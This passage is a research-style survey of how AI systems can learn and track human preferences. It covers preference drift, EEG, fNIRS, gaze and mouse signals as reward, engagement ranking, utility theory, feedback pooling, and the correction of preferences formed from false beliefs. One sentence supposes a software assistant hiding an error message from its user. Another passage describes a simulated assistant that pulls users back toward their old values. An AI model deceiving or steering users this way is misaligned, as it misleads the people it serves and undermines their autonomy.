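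*FleetPilot* (2026) argues that preferences can change within days or hours, too fast for systems that rely on periodic retraining. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao et al., 2026) keeps five written hypotheses about what a user currently wants and reweights them after each choice, without retraining the model. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the user picks a short answer. If "wants brief answers" gave that choice a probability of 80% and "wants detail" gave it 30%, their weights become 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 73% and 27%. The system stores long-term preferences separately from the needs of the current conversation, so a user who wants brief answers about code and long ones about history doesn't seem to keep changing their mind. In a dataset of real users' choices, *HyperTrace* correctly predicted 61% of choices after 20 interactions, compared with 54% for the best alternative.

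Reward models can become outdated too. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) found that standard direct preference optimisation treats a change of preference as errors in the data and learns the old preference, because most of the data reflect it. The paper instead gives older comparisons exponentially less weight. If the weight falls by 10% a month, a comparison from a year ago counts 28% as much (0.9¹²) as one from today. This worked better than the standard method when preferences drifted strongly, and about as well when they drifted little. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't correct an outdated reward.

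An assistant with an outdated model of a user may also slow the change in that user's preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates assistants that close a fraction λ of the gap between their model and the user at each step. If the user changes at a steady rate and λ = 0.1, the model ends up ten steps behind. The simulated assistant also pulls the user back towards their old values, so a record of the user's choices would understate how much they would have changed without the assistant.

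### Data that could separate learning from fatigue

Keswani and colleagues' first two groups used fewer features in later sessions, which could reflect either learning or fatigue. Placing repeated scenarios at both the start and the end of each session could help distinguish the two. Fatigue should build up during the 60 comparisons and mostly wear off before the next session two days later, while learning should still affect a person's first answers in that session.

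Response times are also easy to collect. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that, under its model, choices and response times together can identify a reward function that choices alone cannot. People often answer slowly when they find the options nearly equal, but a tired person may also answer slowly, or may rush, so response times alone would not show whether a preference has changed or the answer is noise.

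Asking participants for their reasons would give more evidence of whether their preferences had changed. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked them why. If a participant stops considering obesity, a researcher could also ask why. An answer like "I decided it was unfair" would suggest learning, while "there was too much to keep track of" would suggest fatigue.

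Another person in the interviews began to use a patient's expected working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. The weight this person gave to working hours depended on how well they believed working hours predict quality of life. If a researcher asked about that belief in every session, a change in the answer could explain a change in the person's choices even though they cared about quality of life as much as before.

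The interviews show that asking people for reasons can change their preferences. A study could therefore ask only a random half of its participants to explain their choices, then compare the two halves to measure how much asking changed their preferences.

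## Physiological signals of preference

Response times are unintentional evidence of preference. Researchers have also tried to infer preferences from brain activity, eye movements and other bodily reactions. No sensor records a preference directly, so a researcher has to assume how the measurement relates to what the person wants.

| Signal | What the sensor records | What a researcher might assume |
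|---|---|---|
| Error-related potential, in electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltage on the scalp just after a person notices a mistake | The person doesn't want what looks like a mistake |
| Blood oxygen, in fMRI and fNIRS | Changes in blood flow that follow brain activity by several seconds | Activity in a brain region means the same thing here as in earlier experiments |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point, and for how long | People look longer at what they like |
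| Pupil size and heart rate | Physical signs of arousal or effort | The arousal is pleasant, or it is unpleasant |
| Facial expression | Movements of the face on video | A smile means approval |

Of the two blood-oxygen methods, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but the person has to lie in a scanner. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead from a headband and reaches only the outer part of the brain.

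### From raw EEG to a reward

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used error potentials to help train a simulated robot arm to carry an object past obstacles. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, followed this up with a similar task. The follow-up works like this:

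1. Twelve people wear EEG caps and watch a robot that sometimes does something unexpected.
2. Software keeps only frequencies between 1 and 20 Hz and cuts the recording into short windows, each timed to the moment the person sees what the robot did.
3. A small neural network, the decoder, learns to tell windows with a robot error from windows without one. The decoder for each person trains only on the other eleven.
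4. For each new window, the decoder outputs p, the probability that the person perceived an error.
5. The software turns this into a reward of 0.5 − p, which is positive when an error is unlikely.
6. It multiplies that reward by a weight, α, and adds it to the ordinary task reward, which covers only success and collisions.

With α = 0.3, an action with p = 0.9 reduces the robot's reward by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and one with p = 0.5 has no effect. The brain signal therefore gives the robot some guidance at every step, while the task reward gives none until the robot succeeds or hits something. But small bonuses add up, so if every action has p = 0.4, the robot collects 3 units of reward over 100 steps without finishing the task.

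| Success rate | Task reward only | With EEG reward | With a detailed hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, late in training | 0% | 39% | 54% |
| Follow-up, best weight | 22% | 37% | Not tested |

Most decoders in the first study were 70–90% accurate. The results varied widely between runs, and the best weight for the EEG reward differed between the two studies. In the first, the robot did best at 0.7, the largest weight tested. In the follow-up, it did best at 0.3, and at 0.5 its success rate fell to 14%, below that of the robot with no EEG reward. The follow-up also concludes that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but in its figures, collisions were below the baseline only at 0.3 and 0.5.

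A more basic problem is that nobody watched these simulated arms. The EEG came from an older public dataset about a different robot. The recordings can serve as feedback on the arm's actions only if the software pairs recorded errors with simulated ones, which requires a rule for what counts as an error. The experiments show that a robot can learn from a signal as noisy as EEG, but they don't test whether it learned what the twelve people wanted.

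### Blood oxygen and choice

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used fNIRS to record brain activity from 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple video games. While people watched, the researchers sometimes made the automated player fail on purpose. Classifiers then used a few seconds of brain data to tell good play from bad. Their average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67% when distinguishing two levels of performance and 46% for three.

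These scores are for people whose data the classifiers had already seen. For new people, the two-level scores ranged from 44% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Calibrating the classifier on a fifth of the new person's data raised them to 52–57%. Even the 67% may be too high, because the windows lasted about five to seven seconds and started one or two seconds apart. Neighbouring windows therefore shared most of their data, and splitting them between the training and test sets would have inflated the score.

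*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm. Adding the signal decoded from these recordings to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to adjust the robot's estimates of Q(s, a), the total value of each action, helped the robot succeed sooner than a baseline that had the same recorded movements but no brain data. This gain shrank when the researchers added noise to the decoder's output, which suggests that the gain came from the signal.

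However, the labels in both fNIRS studies reflect how well the robot performed, not what the participant thought of it. Even if a participant prefers the arm to move slowly, the decoder learns to treat their response to a fast, efficient movement as approval. The 2026 paper acknowledges this and suggests finding labels that capture preferences more directly.

Economists have used choices as the labels instead. Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, scanned people with fMRI while they looked at foods without choosing between them. The researchers fitted a model that linked these passive responses to choices, then used it to predict choices among new foods and by new groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to show the approach is feasible, which could help where no choices are available. But a model that learns from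 choices also learns any mistakes in them, such as Alice ordering a burger because of a misleading article.

Brain activity can sometimes forecast market outcomes better than the choices of the people scanned. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people as they decided whether to fund real crowdfunding projects. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted each person's own decisions. Only nucleus accumbens activity also forecast which projects would reach their funding goals online weeks later, which the participants' decisions failed to do. A second study found the same pattern.

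One possible explanation is that the nucleus accumbens responds to an immediate appeal that many people share, while a decision also reflects personal considerations. If so, what makes the signal good at forecasting a market would also make it a poor guide to what a particular person wants after thinking it over.

### Gaze

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people during 1,800 choices between AI-generated images. People looked at the two images about equally until roughly a second before deciding, and by the moment of choice they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time. The last image a person looked at predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. A model that used all the gaze data except the last look was 68% accurate.

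People looked at the chosen image for slightly longer, 2.30 seconds against 2.13, but the pattern can reverse with text. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded 24 people reading pairs of chatbot answers and found that they spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers. This might be because awkward or confusing writing slows readers down. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original dataset, so they may not match what these readers preferred.

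*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) used ordinary webcams and mouse movements to study 59 online workers as they read chatbot answers. The researchers predicted which of two answers a worker preferred, then used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy | Average gain in score after training |
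|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Text lengths and gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Text lengths and mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Text lengths, gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |

Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, partly because people had to scroll through long answers. Adding gaze to the mouse data improved the predictions slightly but nearly halved the gain from training. The accuracies in the last three rows may be inflated because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the comparisons, including those in the test set. With all features, accuracy was 61%.

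Reward models can also use predicted gaze instead of recorded eye movements. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used a separate model to predict how long readers would look at each word, and fed the predictions to a reward model along with the text. Accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on one set of human preferences and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another. The predictions may help the reward model process the text, but they are computed from the text alone, so they contain no information about the particular person who made the choice.

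Papadopoulos and colleagues note that looking at something can also influence whether a person comes to prefer it. A page layout that draws the eye to one option could therefore change the preference the software is meant to measure.

### From a reaction to a preference

Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a mental state from a brain signal. Its reliability depends on both the decoder and how common the mental state is. Suppose a decoder flags 80% of the actions that a person perceives as errors and 20% of all other actions. If the person perceives an error in 10 of every 100 actions, the decoder flags 8 of those and 18 of the other 90, so only about 31% of its flags are correct.

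Even a correct flag shows only that the person perceived an error. In the dataset behind the robot-arm studies, the errors were actions that violated people's expectations, so surprise and disapproval occurred together. To separate them, an experiment would also need to include unexpected successes and expected failures.

A driving experiment has the same limitation. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, analysed EEG from 20 people who drove in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. They measured the P3, a rise in voltage 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event. They trained a neural network to predict from images of the road whether this response would be strong, and it reached 82% accuracy on balanced data. They then subtracted the predicted probability of a strong response from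 a self-driving system's reward, so the system could train without further EEG.

| Average driving score (out of 100) | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 16 | 45 |
| RLHF, with 2,000 comparisons from three people | 66 | 49 |
| Reward based on predicted EEG | 79 | 57 |

The advantage over RLHF is uncertain because scores varied so much between the five training runs, but the gain over plain reinforcement learning in emergency braking is much larger. The P3 acts as a penalty only because Zhuang and colleagues took it as a sign of difficulty and gave it a negative weight. The response was weaker when an AI system worked the pedals and participants only had to steer, so it partly reflects how much the driver had to do. A passenger with nothing to do might object to a near miss as strongly as a driver. The penalty makes sense in these scenarios because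 the surprises on the road were dangerous, but the same method could penalise the car for a welcome surprise, such as a traffic jam suddenly clearing.

A rise in pupil size or heart rate can also accompany either liking or disliking. Alice's heart might beat faster when a burger arrives because she is excited, because she feels guilty, or because she has just climbed the stairs to her flat. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded pupil size and the skin's electrical activity in their experiment with chatbot answers, but used reading measures to compare preferred and rejected answers.

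Facial expressions can be misleading, even though they seem easier to interpret. One earlier system treated "happy" and "sad" expressions as positive and negative rewards, but people also smile out of politeness or laugh when a robot drops something. According to the 2025 fNIRS paper, some of these systems also require people to adjust their expressions deliberately, which makes the expressions more like statements than involuntary reactions.

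All of these reactions depend on what the person believes is happening. The rater who thought the robot's row of cells wrapped around would probably see a step to the right as a mistake, although it was the best move. A reward based on her error potentials would penalise the robot for that step. If a software assistant hides an error message, its user has nothing to react to, so a brain signal protects against this kind of deception no better than a rating does.

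### Timing, effort and consent

The main advantages of bodily signals are that they are well timed and require little effort. An error potential can show when a robot went wrong, while a comparison between two clips covers all their steps at once. Only 1–3% of users rate chatbot answers, according to earlier research that Chang and colleagues cite, but almost everyone who reads an answer on a computer moves the mouse. Brain signals could also let people who cannot move or speak correct a robot.

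Gaze can reveal how sure someone is of a choice. In the image experiment, people switched their gaze between the two images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The number of switches distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common category. A developer could ask people again about the choices that seem uncertain.

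None of these experiments tested whether a person's reaction matched what they preferred a week later, or after learning more. The signals they measured are responses to whatever is in front of the person. If Alice wore a sensor at dinner, it might detect her craving for a burger. Her instruction to refuse such requests came from thinking about her health and applied to many future meals. No decoder described here was built to detect that kind of preference.

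People can't choose whether to produce an error potential, as they can choose whether to answer a question. Chang and colleagues obtained consent and stored no video, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements secretly. Agreeing to take part in a study also doesn't imply agreeing to every use of the data. The 2025 fNIRS study excluded two people from its analysis because of technical problems or because they did not consent to the release of their brain data. Developers can use predicted gaze without recording anyone, but to learn how a particular user reacted, they still have to collect that user's data.

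## Combining signals and timescales within one person

A bodily signal is one more piece of evidence about Alice, and it may contradict the rest. Suppose she orders a fast-food burger most evenings and smiles while she eats it. But she once told her assistant to refuse such orders, and the next morning she usually says the meal was a mistake. Even if the assistant had accurate records of all four signals, it would still not know what to do at dinner time.

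Neuroscientists separate wanting, the motivation to pursue something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but an addict can crave a drug that no longer gives any pleasure. A third attitude, approving, is the judgement that something fits one's goals or the kind of person one wants to be. Many people like and approve of a hobby they can rarely bring themselves to start. Alice wants the burger, probably likes it and doesn't approve of it.

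A developer might treat choices as evidence of wanting, facial expressions as evidence of liking, and statements as evidence of approving. These pairings are imperfect, because people sometimes choose what they approve of instead of what they want.

### Moments and memories

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". Decision utility, the usual meaning in economics today, is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is pleasure and pain, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. In the paper's example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

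They then define several more specific terms:

- Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels while it lasts.
- Remembered utility is the person's later judgement of the whole episode.
- Predicted utility is what the person believes an outcome will feel like.
- Total utility is a value for the whole episode that an observer calculates from the moments.

The calculation rests on three axioms. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad changes nothing. Improving a moment never makes the whole worse. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. These axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by an undiscounted sum over time, in which each moment counts according to how good or bad it feels, whatever its position in the order. Someone who wants dessert last can still fit the theory, because cake before the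 main course would give them less pleasure at the time.

People's judgements of an episode often disagree with this sum. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and added 30 more as the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found unpleasant. The students reported their discomfort on a dial from 0 to 14. When they later had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

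The long trial has to be worse on any sum of moments, since it adds discomfort and removes none. But people's memories of such episodes tend to follow the average of the worst moment and the end. For the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, the figures are roughly these:

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort after 60 seconds | 8.5 | 8.5 |
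| Discomfort at the end | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Average of the two | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Extra discomfort, in points × seconds | 0 | about 190 |

Of the 21 students who felt more relief, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or none. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. *Back to Bentham?* adds that people almost always pick the shorter trial when they compare descriptions of the two side by side. Their preference in that comparison is good evidence of a mistake because it relies on their own judgement rather than the researchers' theory.

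Memories can matter for other reasons. In a later trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a random half. The extra minute was only mildly uncomfortable, and those patients remembered the procedure as less bad. The researchers hoped that better memories would make patients more willing to return for later examinations. A sum of discomfort over one procedure leaves out this benefit, even though a patient might well accept an extra minute of discomfort for it.

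The sum in *Back to Bentham?* applies only where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility the relevant standard. The paper doesn't claim that only pleasure and pain matter. For example, a novelist who spent ten miserable years on a book might not trade them for ten pleasant ones.

A user who rates a long conversation with a chatbot after it ends is also judging from memory. If the same pattern holds, training on such ratings would reward pleasant final minutes too much. The pattern may not hold, because the experiments used short episodes in which people were passive.

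### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared this kind of ranking with what users say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

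The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
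| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking. So for political tweets, the ranking that people spend more time with is not the one they say they prefer. But across all tweets, users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked ones, so engagement carries some information about what people say they want.

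Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by the person's answers and kept the top ten. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Ranking tweets by what people say they want would therefore have downsides too, at least for other people.

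The re-ranking drew on a limited pool of tweets, since engagement ranking had picked about half of them. People also answered right after reading each tweet, so some answers may have been quick reactions that they would have changed after more thought.

### An impulsive and a reflective system

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company could make its users worse off even if it only wanted to please them. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping the bowl would go away.

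In their model, two systems share control of a person who is scrolling through posts. After each post, the impulsive system moves straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. While it is still interested, the reflective system gets an average value v from each post, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. Every post also costs W, the value of what the person could be doing instead. Once the reflective system has had enough, the person keeps scrolling until the impulsive system lets go. On average,

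posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective system doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

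A company that measures only session length can't tell the second row from the third. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, sessions grow to 15 posts, at which point utility has fallen to zero. Any further increase makes the person quit, even though every earlier measurement looked like progress.

Content that is hard to put down isn't always bad. Suppose it is also more enjoyable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Utility then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5 before falling.

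If the model is right, different actions are evidence about different systems. Only the reflective system decides whether to open the app, so deleting it tells the company more about a person's considered view than continuing to scroll does. In reality, people often open apps on impulse, so the separation is less clean. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, but do not show, that the reflective system's preferences are the person's actual ones, and they therefore measure utility by that system alone.

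### Multiplying the evidence

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general method for combining different kinds of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, and translates each option into something the AI system might do. When someone compares two clips, the options are the clips. When someone switches a robot off, the options are switching it off and letting it continue. Switching it off translates into the robot staying where it is, so the person probably preferred the robot staying there to whatever it was about to do.

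If c is the chosen option, C is the set of options and ψ(c) is the behaviour that c translates into, then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over the options c′ in C. This is Boltzmann rationality again, and each type of feedback can have its own β. To combine several pieces of feedback, the system multiplies their probabilities under each possible reward function.

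Suppose the assistant knows that a healthy dinner and a burger differ by 1 in reward for Alice, but has no idea which is better. It sets β = 2 for her instruction, because she thought about it, and β = 1 for her orders.

| | If the healthy dinner is better | If the burger is better |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she asks it to refuse burgers | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Probability that she then orders one | 0.27 | 0.73 |
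| Product | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The assistant concludes that the healthy dinner is better with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.09), or 73%. A second burger lowers this to 50%. After seven burgers, the assistant is 99% sure that the burger is better.

This calculation is correct if the instruction and the orders are evidence about the same quantity. But the orders may reflect what Alice craves, and the instruction what she approves of. In that case, the assistant has good evidence that she craves burgers and moderately good evidence that she disapproves of them, and the 99% is not the probability of either.

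Combining the two signals gives a stranger result when there is plenty of data on both. Suppose a long record of Alice's orders puts the burger ahead by 1, with a standard error of 0.2, and a long record of her ratings the next morning puts the healthy dinner ahead by 1, with the same standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, multiplying the likelihoods gives a difference of 0 with a standard error of 0.14. The assistant would conclude that Alice hardly cares which meal she eats, with more certainty than either record alone would justify.

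A developer could catch this by comparing the two estimates before combining them. They differ by 2, about seven times the standard error of the difference, so they almost certainly measure different things. With only a few dinners on record, the gap could easily look like noise.

Signals that agree can also mislead. Multiplying their probabilities assumes that the signals are independent given the reward function. If a misleading article has affected both what Alice orders and what she says, the assistant will count the same error twice.

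Jeon and colleagues state the independence assumption, and they warn that a system with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward than a designer could write by hand. The method has practical uses when a single reward function underlies all the feedback. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. A system could use this to decide which type of feedback to ask for next.

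### Reliability and authority

Whether Alice's orders reliably show what she craves is a statistical question, which researchers can study by repeating observations and testing predictions. More data of the same kind won't settle the moral question of whether her cravings should decide her dinner. The cold-water experiment measured both the students' discomfort and their later choices quite well, but the two still conflicted.

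The pooling formula makes it easy to confuse these questions. A developer who thinks that cravings shouldn't count might give Alice's orders a very low β, such as 0.1. But that implies that her orders are nearly random, when in fact she orders a burger most evenings, so the assistant would predict her behaviour badly. It also wouldn't protect her instruction for long, because on the same assumptions as before, her orders would outweigh it by the twenty-first burger.

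A better approach is to estimate the craving and the judgement separately, then decide how much each should count. Some kinds of choice can help with the estimates. Kanwal and Tran mention economic models in which people choose between menus as well as meals. If Alice prefers a restaurant that serves only salads to one that serves the same salads and also burgers, she probably expects to be tempted. Adding burgers to the menu would do no harm to someone without this conflict.

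No layer should have authority over the others in every case. The reflective judgement should often win, but a person with an eating disorder may approve of skipping meals, and then their hunger is the better guide.

### Preferences about preferences

Another possibility is to let people's own views about their preferences decide. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, has proposed a way to do this. He starts from partial preferences, which are simple comparisons a person makes in their own thinking with everything else held equal, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". Some of these are meta-preferences, which are about other preferences or how to combine them.

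According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the procedure sorts the partial preferences by level and combines them one level at a time, starting with the highest. It updates its method after each level and finally produces one utility function over entire histories of the world.

For example, suppose Alice's craving for a burger has a strength of 3 and her wish to stay healthy has a strength of 2. Simple addition favours the burger by 1. If she also believes that cravings shouldn't decide what she eats, the procedure might cut the weight of the craving to a quarter. Her wish to stay healthy then outweighs the craving by 2 − 0.75 = 1.25.

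For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests something close to taking the lowest score instead of adding the scores up, so that doing very well on one preference can't make up for abandoning another. Suppose one plan scores 9 for being adventurous and 1 for being loyal, and another scores 5 and 4. Addition favours the first plan, 10 to 9, but comparing lowest scores favours the second, 4 to 1.

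The main objection in *Some Comments* is that most of the proposal is designed by hand. Image recognition researchers designed features by hand for a long time, but much larger models with more computing power and almost no hand-designed features did better. The same could happen with learning what people value.

A more specific objection is that people are unreliable sources on how to combine their own preferences, and often say things about it that would be disastrous to act on. Alice might sincerely say that her cravings should never count, without meaning that she should never eat birthday cake again. The procedure would apply her mistake to every preference below it. It also has to work out which mental model each comparison belongs to, which brings back the problem of inferring beliefs and preferences together.

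People's meta-preferences also depend on their upbringing and circumstances. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and obedience. Someone who learned as a child that good people obey may approve of their own obedience on reflection, and a top-down method would strengthen it.

Finally, the designer has to choose how to measure the strength of a preference, when to add scores and when to take the lowest, and how strong a meta-preference must be before it can change the method. Armstrong accepts that some of these choices are arbitrary. He aims for an acceptable result rather than the best one, and he expects, based on argument rather than experiments, that different reasonable starting points would all lead to acceptable results.

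An assistant can help Alice with dinner tonight without a complete utility function. It could tell her that the food she orders conflicts with her instruction, and ask which to follow. Her answer may depend on whether it asks at noon or when she is hungry.

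## Preferences corrected for false or uncertain beliefs

Alice's answer may also rest on a mistake, such as a false belief from the misleading article about fast food. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), in which a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to add tonic to a glass of petrol that he believes is gin.

Bernard Williams gives the example of a man who is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin. Williams holds that the man has no reason to drink it, although he thinks he has. If he wants to drink the contents of the bottle, he wants that only because of a false belief. If he wants gin, nothing is wrong with the want, but this bottle won't satisfy it. Drinking would still be rational given what he believes.

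The example suggests an argument about how to help people:

1. Some of what people want depends on what they believe.
2. When such a belief is false, getting what they ask for doesn't give them what they were after.
3. There is something they would want instead if their beliefs were correct.
4. A helper should serve that corrected want.

All four steps look safe in the example where the drink is petrol, but they are less secure when learning the truth would change the person's final preferences as well as their choice of means.

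### Actual and informed preferences

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes actual preferences, which people express in their choices and statements, from informed preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. In the 1970s he had called these manifest and true preferences. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which doesn't work against his type of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, so Ron's informed preference is for A.

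Harsanyi thinks economists and philosophers should use informed preferences to judge how well off people are. He also leaves out preferences he considers spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or a fashionable taste that someone has talked themselves into. But he doesn't think every uninformed preference needs correcting. Someone who drinks coffee every morning has never compared it with all the alternatives, but would probably gain little by doing so, and the habit saves time.

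Philosophers have developed this idea into full-information accounts of what is good for a person. In 1979 Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. In 1986 Peter Railton defined a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want.

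Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why Railton treats a person's fully informed self as an adviser instead of copying that self's tastes. The fully informed version of an uneducated labourer, for example, has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. He would like a hard problem to work on, but this has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

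### Replacing the person's probabilities

The simplest correction doesn't need an ideal adviser. It keeps the person's utility function and replaces their probabilities, b, with better-supported ones, q. The corrected value of an act f is

Σ q(s) · u(f(s) | i, t).

Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander software similarly kept the player's goal but used the game's real physics. The new probabilities don't have to be certainties. Harsanyi points out that nobody can predict the future, so being informed about it means assigning reasonable probabilities to the likely possibilities.

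Suppose Ron has one of two types of pneumonia. A cures only the first and B cures only the second. Recovery is worth 10 to Ron, staying ill is worth 0, and A's side effects subtract 2 whether or not it works. If p is the probability that he has the first type, A is worth 10p − 2 and B is worth 10(1 − p).

| Probability of the first type (p) | Value of A | Value of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
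| 20% (Ron's belief) | 0 | 8 | B |
| 50% | 3 | 5 | B |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | A |
| 90% (his doctor's estimate) | 7 | 1 | A |

Ron prefers B to A by 8. If we replace his probability with his doctor's, A is better by 6, even though his desire to recover and his dislike of side effects have not changed.

If the evidence puts p between 50% and 70%, the correction doesn't determine which medicine Ron should take. A test may help more than further argument. At p = 60%, either medicine is worth 4 on average, but a test that identified the type with certainty would let him take the right one, which is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8 on average, a gain of 4.8. At p = 90%, the same test would add only 1.2. If no test exists and p is around 60%, a helper has no good reason to override Ron's choice.

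The correction also requires estimating Ron's utility separately from his beliefs, because otherwise his request for B could be mistaken for a strong dislike of A's side effects.

### When information changes the person

Ron and the gin drinker are wrong only about the means to something they want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, also considers people who don't know what an option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, but would love it after one bite. Learning how it tastes changes what the person wants for its own sake.

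It isn't obvious why the new preference should count for more than the old one. The philosopher David Enoch compares the problem to fixing a watch. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, so the watch can be wrong. If the reading determined the time, any reading would be right and replacing the battery would be pointless. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it is unclear why anyone should improve those desires first.

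Sobel replies that a desire based on false beliefs about an option isn't really a desire for that option. He compares correcting such desires to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the person cleanse their palate between flavours so that each one tastes as it really does, and they can do this without any view about which flavour the person should prefer.

This reply works only if a person can get an accurate picture of every option, and Sobel himself had doubted this in 1994. Experiencing some options can make it impossible to experience others accurately. For example, someone who has had many first kisses with different people can't find out what another would be like for a person who had never been kissed.

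Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity. Each life can be fully appreciated only by a different sort of person. Someone who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that they might have no settled personality from which to prefer one.

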